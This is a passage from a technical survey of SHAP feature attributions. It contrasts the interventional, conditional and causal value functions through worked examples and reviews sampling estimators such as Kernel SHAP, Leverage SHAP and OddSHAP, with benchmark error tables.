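Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a person is 195 cm tall. The interventional version uses the weights of everyone in the background data, including very short people, while the conditional version uses only the weights of people who are 195 cm tall. Many papers call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of feature space where real data lie.

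A single baseline is easy to understand but hard to choose. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the data code men as 1, his gender gets −10 from an equivalent model. A baseline of feature means removes this discrepancy in linear models, but it describes a person who is half male and half female.

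Lundberg and Lee used all three versions in 2017. They defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation and then simplified it in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \;\approx\; f\bigl(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr).$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent, and the second that the model is linear. Together, the two steps give a single baseline made of the feature means. Kernel SHAP normally stops after the first step, so it computes interventional values even though the paper defines SHAP values as conditional. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the tree software also use the interventional version by default.

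### A feature and its copy

The difference is easiest to see when one feature duplicates another. Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. We want to explain the prediction of 1 for the input (1, 1).

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional | Baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
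| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attributions $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |

Under the conditional value function, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so learning $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Under the interventional value function, $x_1$ still varies freely when only $x_2$ is known, so $x_2$ never adds anything.

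Interventional SHAP values are the average of the baseline attributions over all the baselines in the background data. The baseline column uses a baseline of (0, 0), which gives attributions of (1, 0). A baseline of (1, 1) would give attributions of (0, 0). The two baselines are equally common in the data, so the interventional values are the simple average of these attributions, (0.5, 0).

The conditional values give half the credit to a feature that the formula never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* and point out that it doesn't violate null effects, because adding $x_2$ first changes $v$.

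Weaker correlations have a smaller effect. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) consider the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the interventional values are 1, 2 and 3 regardless of correlation. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the conditional values for $x_2$ and $x_3$ both approach 2.5.

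There is more than one way to draw the absent features regardless of the known ones. The interventional version draws all the absent features from the same background row, which preserves the correlations among them. Datta and colleagues draw each absent feature separately. For the model $x_1 x_2$ and the duplicated coin flips, drawing both features together gives a base value of 0.5, while drawing them separately gives 0.25, because half of the draws then mix a 0 with a 1.

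### Axioms for the model instead of the game

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the Shapley axioms guarantee properties of the game $v$, while users care about properties of the model $f$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), they argue that an attribution method should give zero to any feature the model ignores, a condition they call "dummy". Unlike null effects, which applies to the game, dummy applies to the model's formula. Conditional values violate dummy, as the copied coin flip shows, so someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it ignores.

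They also expect that if a model's output never falls when a feature increases, the feature's attribution shouldn't fall either. Their counterexample is the model $100x + y$ with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 increases the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution of $y$ drops from about 16 to about −8. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$ in these data, so a low $y$ is a sign of a high output.

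Their third objection applies to one way of estimating conditional values from sparse data, not to the definition. Suppose we estimate the conditional expectation by averaging over the training rows that match $x$ exactly on the known features. If every value in $x$ is unique, as is common with continuous measurements, then any known feature leaves only one matching row, $x$ itself. The first feature in every order therefore gets all the credit, and after averaging over orders, all features get the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a linear model of diabetes progression that uses only three of the ten features in its training data. If someone added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten would get the same attribution. Averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

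They also report that conditional values violate linearity, which would matter for ensembles of trees. However, their example explains two models using one feature each, then explains the sum of the models using both features. If both features are players in all three explanations, the conditional attributions do add up, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

As an alternative, they propose Baseline Shapley, which uses $v_{\text{base}}$. They use a theorem about cost sharing to prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a list of conditions on the model itself. These include efficiency, linearity, symmetry, the two conditions above, and invariance to units, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the attributions.

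This is a stronger uniqueness result than Lundberg and Lee's because it leaves no value function to choose. The baseline must still be chosen, which Sundararajan and Najmi see as useful flexibility. A bank explaining a refusal could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that all the credit goes to features she can change. When no baseline is an obvious choice, they suggest averaging over many, which gives the interventional version. Averaging preserves the dummy condition, linearity and the condition on increasing features, so their main objections don't apply to interventional values.

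### Setting an input or observing it

Janzing and colleagues reach the interventional version by a different route. They use the distinction in causal inference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value, which Judea Pearl writes as $do(X_S = x_S)$. Observing a low barometer reading changes our forecast of rain, but setting the needle by hand does not. Their argument has four steps:

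1. To explain an output is to say which of the algorithm's inputs were responsible for it, and this is a causal question.
2. We measure the effect of a cause by setting it, because an observed value also carries information about other causes.
3. The inputs to an algorithm are distinct from the real-world features they record. We can type a different height into the computer without changing anyone's weight.
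4. Setting some inputs therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.

The last expression is the interventional value function, which explains its name. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have used their approximation as the definition. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. Their argument doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another in the world, because it concerns only the computer program.

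Janzing and colleagues also disagree with Sundararajan and Najmi about symmetry. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 20%. For the input (2, 2), their attributions are 0.1 and 0.8. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry because the formula treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues find the difference reasonable because the second value is further from its average and so explains more of the unusually high output.

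### Inputs that cannot occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional values in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. In their view, $v(S)$ should represent the prediction we would expect if we knew only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation is the best such prediction under squared error, because it uses all the information the known features carry about the others. Features in real data are rarely independent, so ignoring their dependence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

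"Wrong" here means far from the conditional values. Janzing and colleagues would reject that standard, because they want to know how the inputs affect the output, not what can be inferred about one input from another. More accurate estimates can't settle this disagreement.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) raises an objection that does not depend on this starting point. Interventional values require running the model on spliced inputs, with some features from $x$ and the rest from other rows. In images of handwritten digits, this produces patchworks of two digits. The model never saw such inputs in training, and its outputs for them may be meaningless, so an explanation that relies on them can be an unreliable guide to how the model behaves on real data.

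Frye and colleagues tested this with synthetic data containing outliers. In a normal data point, all 20 features were noisy readings of a single hidden bit. In an outlier, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. They trained a detector that identified every outlier, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at minimal noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values had a much lower error rate.

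The interventional method failed because splicing created new outliers. Combining features from a point whose hidden bit was 0 with features from a point whose bit was 1 breaks the correlations that the detector checks. The experiment is strong evidence against the interventional method for models whose output depends on whether features fit together. However, the conditional method had an advantage, because the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data and did not have to estimate it.

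Conditional and interventional values also differ in how they treat models that agree on all real inputs. When $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the model $3x_1 - 2x_2$ makes the same predictions as the model $x_1$. Conditional values depend only on outputs for real data, so they are (0.25, 0.25) for both models. Interventional values are (0.5, 0) for $x_1$ and (1.5, −1) for $3x_1 - 2x_2$. Frye and colleagues regard the conditional result as correct because the two models behave identically in practice. But an engineer might want to know that the models differ, because if a faulty sensor later reported $x_2 = 0$ when $x_1 = 1$, $3x_1 - 2x_2$ would output 3 and $x_1$ would output 1.

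If a classifier's output equals the true probability of an outcome, the conditional value $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the true probability given the features in $S$. Frye and colleagues tested this connection with a random forest trained to predict LSD use from whether people had used ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the averaged conditional values for the original forest. So for a good model, conditional values come close to what Štrumbelj and Kononenko first measured by retraining.

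Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that averages as in the interventional version but keeps only realistic combinations of features. With the copied coin flip, it would exclude the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only $x_1 = 1$ is then compatible with $x_2 = 1$, so each feature again gets 0.25, as in the conditional version.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP values are right in general. Interventional values are "true to the model" because they credit only the features that the model uses. Conditional values are "true to the data" because they also reflect correlations between features.

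Interventional and conditional SHAP values can differ for a feature the model doesn't use. In one example, a linear model trained on health-survey records of 25,535 people predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero. When it was included among the features to explain, it received a nonzero conditional value because it was correlated with the inputs, and their relative importance fell. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which unused columns the analyst lists.

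A model that excludes a sensitive attribute can still depend on it through correlated features, and conditional SHAP values can reveal this by giving the attribute credit. Sundararajan and Najmi worried that this credit might lead readers to think the model uses the attribute directly. The conditional value alone doesn't show whether the credit comes from direct use or correlation, but comparing it with the interventional value can help.

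Chen and colleagues then tested each version on a task where they expected it to do better. In the first task, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution equals the change in output from replacing it with its average. Applicants in the test can also change one feature while all the others stay fixed, which is often impossible in real life.

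The second task was to find genes that influence a drug response. The gene-expression data came from real leukaemia patients, but the response was simulated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The model was a lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40 at each position in the ranking than interventional values did, because conditional values gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But changing the model can have a similar effect. An elastic net, which biologists use more often for this purpose, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so its interventional values spread the credit too.

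The researchers concluded that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting where people use it, which is particularly unhelpful for judging its effects on real populations. For example, a bank's model may give zero weight to an applicant's neighbourhood and still reject most applicants from a particular one. An auditor may need to know both facts.

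Theory is of only limited help in choosing a value function. According to *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), researchers have only recently begun to propose theoretical criteria for this choice.

### Causes in the real world

Neither version distinguishes a cause from its effect. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept the first two steps of Janzing's argument but reject the third. They want to know what would happen if we set a feature in the world, where changing one feature can change others. Their value function is

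$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

where the absent features respond to the change as they would in reality.

For the model $f = x_1$ and the input (1, 1), the attributions now depend on why the two features are equal. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if something else causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the attributions are 0.5 and 0. In all these cases, the conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25, and the interventional values are 0.5 and 0.

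Heskes and colleagues divide each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from giving the model the feature's value, and the indirect effect from the resulting change in the other features. Interventional values contain only direct effects, so they don't capture a root cause that works entirely through other features.

One example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and does not use the season, although the season affects the temperature. Suppose the model adds 10 rentals for each degree above the annual average of 10°C. On a 13°C day, it predicts 30 more rentals than average. The normal temperature is 4°C in winter and 14°C in autumn.

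| Day | Interventional: season, temperature | Causal: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 13°C in winter | 0, 30 | −30, 60 |
| 13°C in autumn | 0, 30 | 20, 10 |

The causal values show that 13°C is warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues think this is closer to how people explain events, by comparing them with what would have been normal. Conditional and causal values would be the same here, but they would differ for a model of hotel bookings that uses the season and ignores the temperature. The temperature would get credit under conditional values because it reveals the season, but not under causal values, because changing the temperature doesn't change the season.

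*RelShap* (2026) calculates how credit is divided in a linear model when one feature (the derived feature) is a function of another (the root). If the derived feature does not also determine the root, half of its credit moves to the root. The causal value function would give the same result if the root caused the derived feature.

Causal Shapley values require causal knowledge that analysts often lack, although partial knowledge can be enough, as it is for asymmetric Shapley values. Unlike asymmetric values, causal Shapley values weight all feature orders equally and so preserve symmetry.

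### Estimating conditional expectations

Interventional values are easy to estimate by replacing the absent features with values from background rows and averaging the outputs. Conditional values are harder to estimate because each coalition requires a different conditional distribution.

One family of methods generates plausible values for the absent features, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. The other trains a regression to predict the model's output from $x_S$ alone. This estimates $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ directly, because the conditional expectation is the prediction that minimises squared error. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared six classes of methods in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*.

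| Class | How it estimates $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ |
|---|---|
| Independence | averages over random training rows, as in the interventional version |
| Empirical | averages over training rows similar to $x$ on the known features |
| Parametric | assumes a distribution, such as the multivariate normal, and samples from it |
| Generative | trains a flexible model to generate the absent features |
| Separate regression | trains a new regression for every coalition |
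| Surrogate regression | trains one regression for all coalitions, with the absent features masked |

In simulations with eight features, the researchers could compare the estimates with the true conditional values. Parametric methods were usually the most accurate if they assumed the right distribution or one close to it. Otherwise, generative methods were a good choice when the features were weakly or moderately dependent, and separate regressions were a good choice when they were strongly dependent. The independence method did well when the features were independent but was often the worst when they were strongly dependent. Regression worked best when it resembled the model being explained, such as a tree-based regression for a tree-based model.

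The methods also differed in speed. In one simulation, sampling from a normal distribution took about 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions, because it ran the model almost 16 million times. A separate-regression method took less than two minutes to train and then explained all 250 in half a second.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) also tried to avoid the training. They used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new table as context and predicts without further training, so it can handle each coalition in turn.

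The true values are unknown for real data, so both studies score a method by the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the method's estimate of $v(S)$. Even perfect estimates would not score zero, but a lower score indicates estimates closer to the conditional expectation. The table gives the score of the independence method, the best score among the earlier methods and the best score among six versions of TabPFN with separate regression.

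| Dataset | Features | Independence | Best earlier method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | 8.68 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.14 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census income) | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

TabPFN had the best score on three of the five datasets, though its lead on the diabetes data was tiny. It took about 4 minutes on the full abalone data, while the best earlier method took about 12 hours. On the census data, it took 3 days instead of 35. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods did not, so the times are not directly comparable.

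Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse on the last two datasets, where the explained models were tree-based. That description fits the census data but understates the difference on wine, where TabPFN closed only about a fifth of the gap between the independence method and the best one. The choice of estimator still depends on the model. The independence method's poor scores don't count against interventional values, because the score measures distance from the conditional expectation.

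Software for conditional values includes the R package shapr, which offers many of these methods. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that shapr does not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees, so users may be unable to tell how much of an attribution is estimation error.

Estimation becomes harder when data vary over both space and time. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) tested ten attribution methods on data such as recordings of people walking. They built five synthetic datasets for which they could calculate reference Shapley values, and compared each method's results with the values for its own type of game. Generating realistic replacements for absent features improved the explanations only when the generating model was accurate. How features were defined, such as by joint, time window or a combination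 of the two, mattered more than how absent ones were filled in. The games in this study fill in average values and run the model once, instead of averaging its outputs, so the results may not carry over exactly to the value functions defined above. On three real datasets, which had no true values for comparison, standard quality measures gave conflicting results about which method was best.

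## Estimating SHAP values for any model

For any value function, the Shapley formula requires the values of all $2^M$ coalitions of the $M$ features. With the interventional value function and 100 background rows, each coalition takes up to 100 runs of the model. If one run takes a millisecond, explaining a single prediction takes under two minutes with ten features, 29 hours with twenty and more than three years with thirty.

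Model-agnostic methods estimate SHAP values by evaluating a limited number of coalitions. They make no assumptions about the model's structure that could shorten the calculation.

### Permutation sampling

Since the Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, we can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the base value $v(\varnothing)$ and make the features known one at a time in that order, calculating $v$ after each step.
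3. Credit each feature with the change in $v$ at its step.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

Each new order requires evaluating at most $M - 1$ new coalitions, because $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ are the same in every order. The estimates are unbiased, so they would be right on average over many repetitions. They also satisfy local accuracy exactly, because the credits from each order add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The older Shapley sampling values lack this guarantee because they use a separate sample for each feature.

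In the tree that requires all five symptoms, each symptom has a SHAP value of 62, but it adds 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 points depending on its place in the order. These contributions have a standard deviation of about 55, so an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes 400 orders.

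Following each order with its reverse halves the standard error with less computation. If a symptom comes first in one order, it comes last in the reverse, and its two contributions average 85. If it comes second, it comes fourth in the reverse, and the average is 50. If it comes in the middle, it contributes 40 both times. These averages vary much less than the single contributions, so the estimate from 50 pairs, or 100 orders, has a standard error of only 2.7 points.

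### Kernel SHAP

In permutation sampling, each coalition's value helps to estimate at most two features' attributions: that of the feature that has just joined and that of the next one. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses each coalition to estimate all of them at once. It treats the SHAP values as the coefficients of a linear regression, in which each coalition is a data point, the switches are the inputs and $v(S)$ is the output:

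$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0<|S|<M} \pi(|S|)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

The weight $\pi(s)$ is the Shapley kernel, which depends only on the coalition's size $s$. For four features, the weights are as follows.

| Size $s$ | Coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
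| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

At $s = 0$ and $s = M$ the formula divides by zero. An infinite weight means that the regression may not miss that point at all, so the fit must pass exactly through the base value and the prediction. This gives two constraints:

$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

Software uses them to eliminate two unknowns, $\phi_0$ and one of the attributions, and never has to handle an infinite number.

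The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a coalition of one feature gets the same weight as a coalition of all but one, whereas LIME's weights favour coalitions close to the full input. Lundberg and Lee showed that with the Shapley kernel's weights, and no penalty for complexity, the regression returns the Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they found that Charnes and co-authors had published an equivalent result in 1988. Van Batenburg considers Lundberg and Lee's 2017 proof incomplete and supplies a full one.

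Models A and B are small enough to solve by hand. With two features, only the two single-symptom coalitions have finite weights, and both weights are 1/2, so we can ignore them. In Model A, knowing either symptom alone raises the output by 20 points, and the attributions must add up to 60. The regression minimises

$$(20 - \phi_{\text{fever}})^2 + (20 - \phi_{\text{cough}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_{\text{fever}} + \phi_{\text{cough}} = 60,$$

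which gives 30 and 30. In Model B, fever alone still adds 20, but cough alone adds 25 and the total is 65. The regression now minimises

$$(20 - \phi_{\text{fever}})^2 + (25 - \phi_{\text{cough}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_{\text{fever}} + \phi_{\text{cough}} = 65.$$

Replacing $\phi_{\text{cough}}$ with $65 - \phi_{\text{fever}}$ turns this into $(20 - \phi_{\text{fever}})^2 + (40 - \phi_{\text{fever}})^2$. This sum is smallest when $\phi_{\text{fever}}$ is 30, the average of fever's two marginal contributions, 20 and 40. Cough gets the remaining 35. Lundberg and Lee give the same intuition for the general case, which is that Shapley values are differences of averages and least squares finds averages.

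The full regression needs all $2^M$ coalitions, so on its own it saves nothing. Its advantage is that we can fit it to a sample:

1. Calculate $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$.
2. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel.
3. For each coalition, fill in the absent features from the background rows, run the model and average the outputs.
4. Fit the additive model to these averages under the two constraints. The fit needs no further weights, because the sampling has already favoured the coalitions with high weights.

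If the budget allows, the SHAP library evaluates every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes and samples only from the rest.

### Which properties survive sampling

The two constraints make Kernel SHAP's estimates satisfy local accuracy exactly, even with a tiny sample, so a correct sum of attributions is not evidence that the sample was large enough.

Symmetry and consistency hold only in the limit, when the sample covers all the coalitions. Suppose a model outputs 6 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature's SHAP value is 2. If Kernel SHAP evaluates only the coalitions {1} and {2}, which both give an output of 0, it minimises $\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2$ subject to the three values summing to 6. The solution is 0, 0 and 6, although the three features play identical roles.

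Now suppose the model ignores feature 3 and outputs 6 whenever features 1 and 2 are both present. The correct values are 3, 3 and 0. But {1} and {2} are still worth 0, so the estimates are again 0, 0 and 6, and all the credit goes to a feature with no effect. Feature 3 also contributes nothing in a model that always outputs 0, but its estimate there is 0 instead of 6, so the estimates violate consistency too.

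Permutation sampling preserves more of the properties. Averaging over any fixed sample of feature orders satisfies local accuracy, consistency and null effects, while symmetry is guaranteed only in the limit of many samples. Consistency compares two models, so it is guaranteed only if the analyst uses the same orders for both. With a fresh sample for each model, a feature's estimate can fall by chance even if all its contributions have risen.

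### Why complements help

When practical versions of Kernel SHAP draw a coalition $S$, they also evaluate its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In the three-feature example, this adds {2, 3} and {1, 3}, which are worth 0 in both models. The estimates become 3, 3 and 0, which is correct for the model that ignores feature 3 but still wrong for the model that needs all three. No estimator could be correct for both models from these coalitions alone, because the models differ only in the value of {1, 2}.

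Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works. They prove that Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(N \setminus S)$ between complementary coalitions. With two features, for example, the formula is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(12) - v(\varnothing) + v(1) - v(2)\bigr].$$

For fever in Model B, this gives (90 − 25 + 45 − 50)/2 = 30. Pairing a coalition with its complement cancels whatever the two have in common, so the shared part doesn't disturb the regression. Paired Kernel SHAP therefore recovers the exact SHAP values if the model's interactions involve at most two features at a time and the sample contains enough different pairs.

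In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size tested.

### The 2017 comparison

Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP against Shapley sampling values and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For each tree, they tracked the estimate for one feature of one input as the number of model evaluations grew, repeating it 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling values for the same accuracy, particularly when it used a form of regression that favours sparse solutions. LIME's values could differ considerably from the SHAP values.

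This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered only two inputs and the sampling method it tested uses separate evaluations for each feature. Permutation sampling, which shares evaluations across features, is a stronger competitor. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) compared it with Kernel SHAP on eight datasets in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. Kernel SHAP's average error was about 40% lower than that of permutation sampling, but on breast cancer data it was twice as high.

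### Two ways to reduce the error

The newer estimators look very different from one another, but Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of them share the same main error term. For $m$ independently sampled coalitions, a feature's mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl[\gamma(S)\,\bigl(v(S) - h(S)\bigr)\bigr].$$

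Here $\gamma(S)$ is the coalition's weight in the Shapley formula divided by the probability of drawing it, and the surrogate $h$ is a simpler function that approximates $v$. In Kernel SHAP, $h$ is the best additive fit, so the error comes from the interactions an additive model misses. Some sampling methods use no surrogate ($h = 0$), so their error depends on the size of $v$ itself. Adding 1,000 to all of a model's outputs would make their estimates much noisier without changing any SHAP value.

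There are therefore two ways to improve an estimator without more evaluations, which are to change which coalitions it draws and to find a better surrogate. Liu and colleagues' own method, EASE, does both. It uses a pilot sample to choose the sampling probabilities, then draws new coalitions and fits the surrogate that minimises the estimated error. They report lower errors than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations.

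### Drawing better coalitions: Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes only the sampling probabilities. With 100 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of one feature 25 times as often as coalitions of 50. Leverage SHAP makes every size from 1 to $M - 1$ equally likely and adjusts the regression weights to compensate. It is named after leverage scores, which measure how strongly each data point can influence a regression. Musco and Witter show that a coalition of $s$ features has a leverage score of $1/\binom{M}{s}$, so each size has the same total score.

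They also prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $M \log M$ is enough for a fit nearly as good as the regression on all $2^M$ coalitions. How close this brings the attributions to the true SHAP values depends on how well an additive model can fit $v$.

The table shows average errors with ten evaluations per feature. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and true attributions, divided by the squared size of the true ones. All the models were boosted trees, for which exact SHAP values are available.

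| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

The square roots of these numbers give the error relative to the size of the attributions as a whole. On the health survey, this was about 23% with basic Kernel SHAP, 8% with the library's version and 7% with Leverage SHAP. The library's version already uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice, which matters more here than Leverage SHAP's new sampling probabilities.

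### Better surrogates

Witter and colleagues allow any surrogate whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Their method, Regression MSR, relies on additivity:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(h) + \phi_i(v - h).$$

The method fits $h$ to the sampled coalitions, calculates $\phi_i(h)$ exactly and uses sampling only to estimate the remainder. The remainder would look too small if it were estimated from the same coalitions used to fit $h$, so the method fits $h$ on 90% of the sample and estimates the remainder from the other 10%. It does this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time. The resulting estimates are unbiased, unlike those of Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP.

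With boosted trees as the surrogate, the method had the lowest average error at 40 evaluations per feature. The table shows relative squared errors multiplied by 10,000.

| Estimator | Adult | Breast cancer | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 42.6 | 10.7 | 14.8 |
| Kernel SHAP (SHAP library) | 15.7 | 23.0 | 8.8 |
| Leverage SHAP | 5.4 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| Regression MSR with trees | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

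As square roots, the average errors range from about 4% for permutation sampling to 1% for Regression MSR. These errors are relative to all the attributions together, so the estimate for a feature with a small SHAP value can still be very inaccurate or have the wrong sign.

Regression MSR did worse than Kernel SHAP with smaller samples, because trees need enough data to learn from. The benchmark may also overstate its performance, because the models being explained for datasets with 30 or more features were random forests, which a tree surrogate can approximate well. *Verified SHAP* (2026) tested the estimators against exact SHAP values for neural networks with more features than earlier studies could handle. Leverage SHAP again beat Kernel SHAP, but the tree version's performance varied widely between datasets.

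*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses polynomials instead of trees. It adds terms to the regression that apply only when two or more particular features are all known, then divides each term's coefficient equally among its features. For Model B, the polynomial is $25 + 20z'_1 + 25z'_2 + 20z'_1z'_2$. Each symptom gets half of the joint 20 points, so the SHAP values are 30 and 35. Like Kernel SHAP, PolySHAP reaches the exact values once it has evaluated every coalition.

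Kernel SHAP with paired coalitions provably gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all the two-feature terms, so any gain over it has to come from terms for three or more features. The number of three-feature terms grows quickly, from 364 with 14 features to 161,700 with 100. With 60 or more features, PolySHAP could include only a few of these terms and improved on Kernel SHAP only modestly.

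OddSHAP, from the study that explained pairing, drops every term that cannot affect the Shapley values and keeps only the most important of the rest, which it finds with boosted trees. The next table compares it with other methods at roughly 100 evaluations per feature. Each number is the method's mean squared error divided by that of Leverage SHAP, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Task and number of features | Permutation sampling | PolySHAP, up to three features per term | Regression MSR with trees | OddSHAP |
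|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 14 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Real estate, 15 | 16 | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Images, 16 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer, 30 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Health survey, 79 | 5.6 | – | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime rates, 101 | 3.6 | – | 0.75 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven estimators in the study, but no method was best on every dataset. PolySHAP was about a thousand times as accurate as Leverage SHAP on the real-estate data and no better on the film reviews. Regression MSR was best on text and images but much worse than Leverage SHAP on the cancer data.

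### Choosing coalitions adaptively

All the estimators in the last table draw coalitions by rules that don't depend on how particular features behave. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions based on earlier results. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of each coalition and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. At each step, the algorithm evaluates the pair with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the SHAP values.

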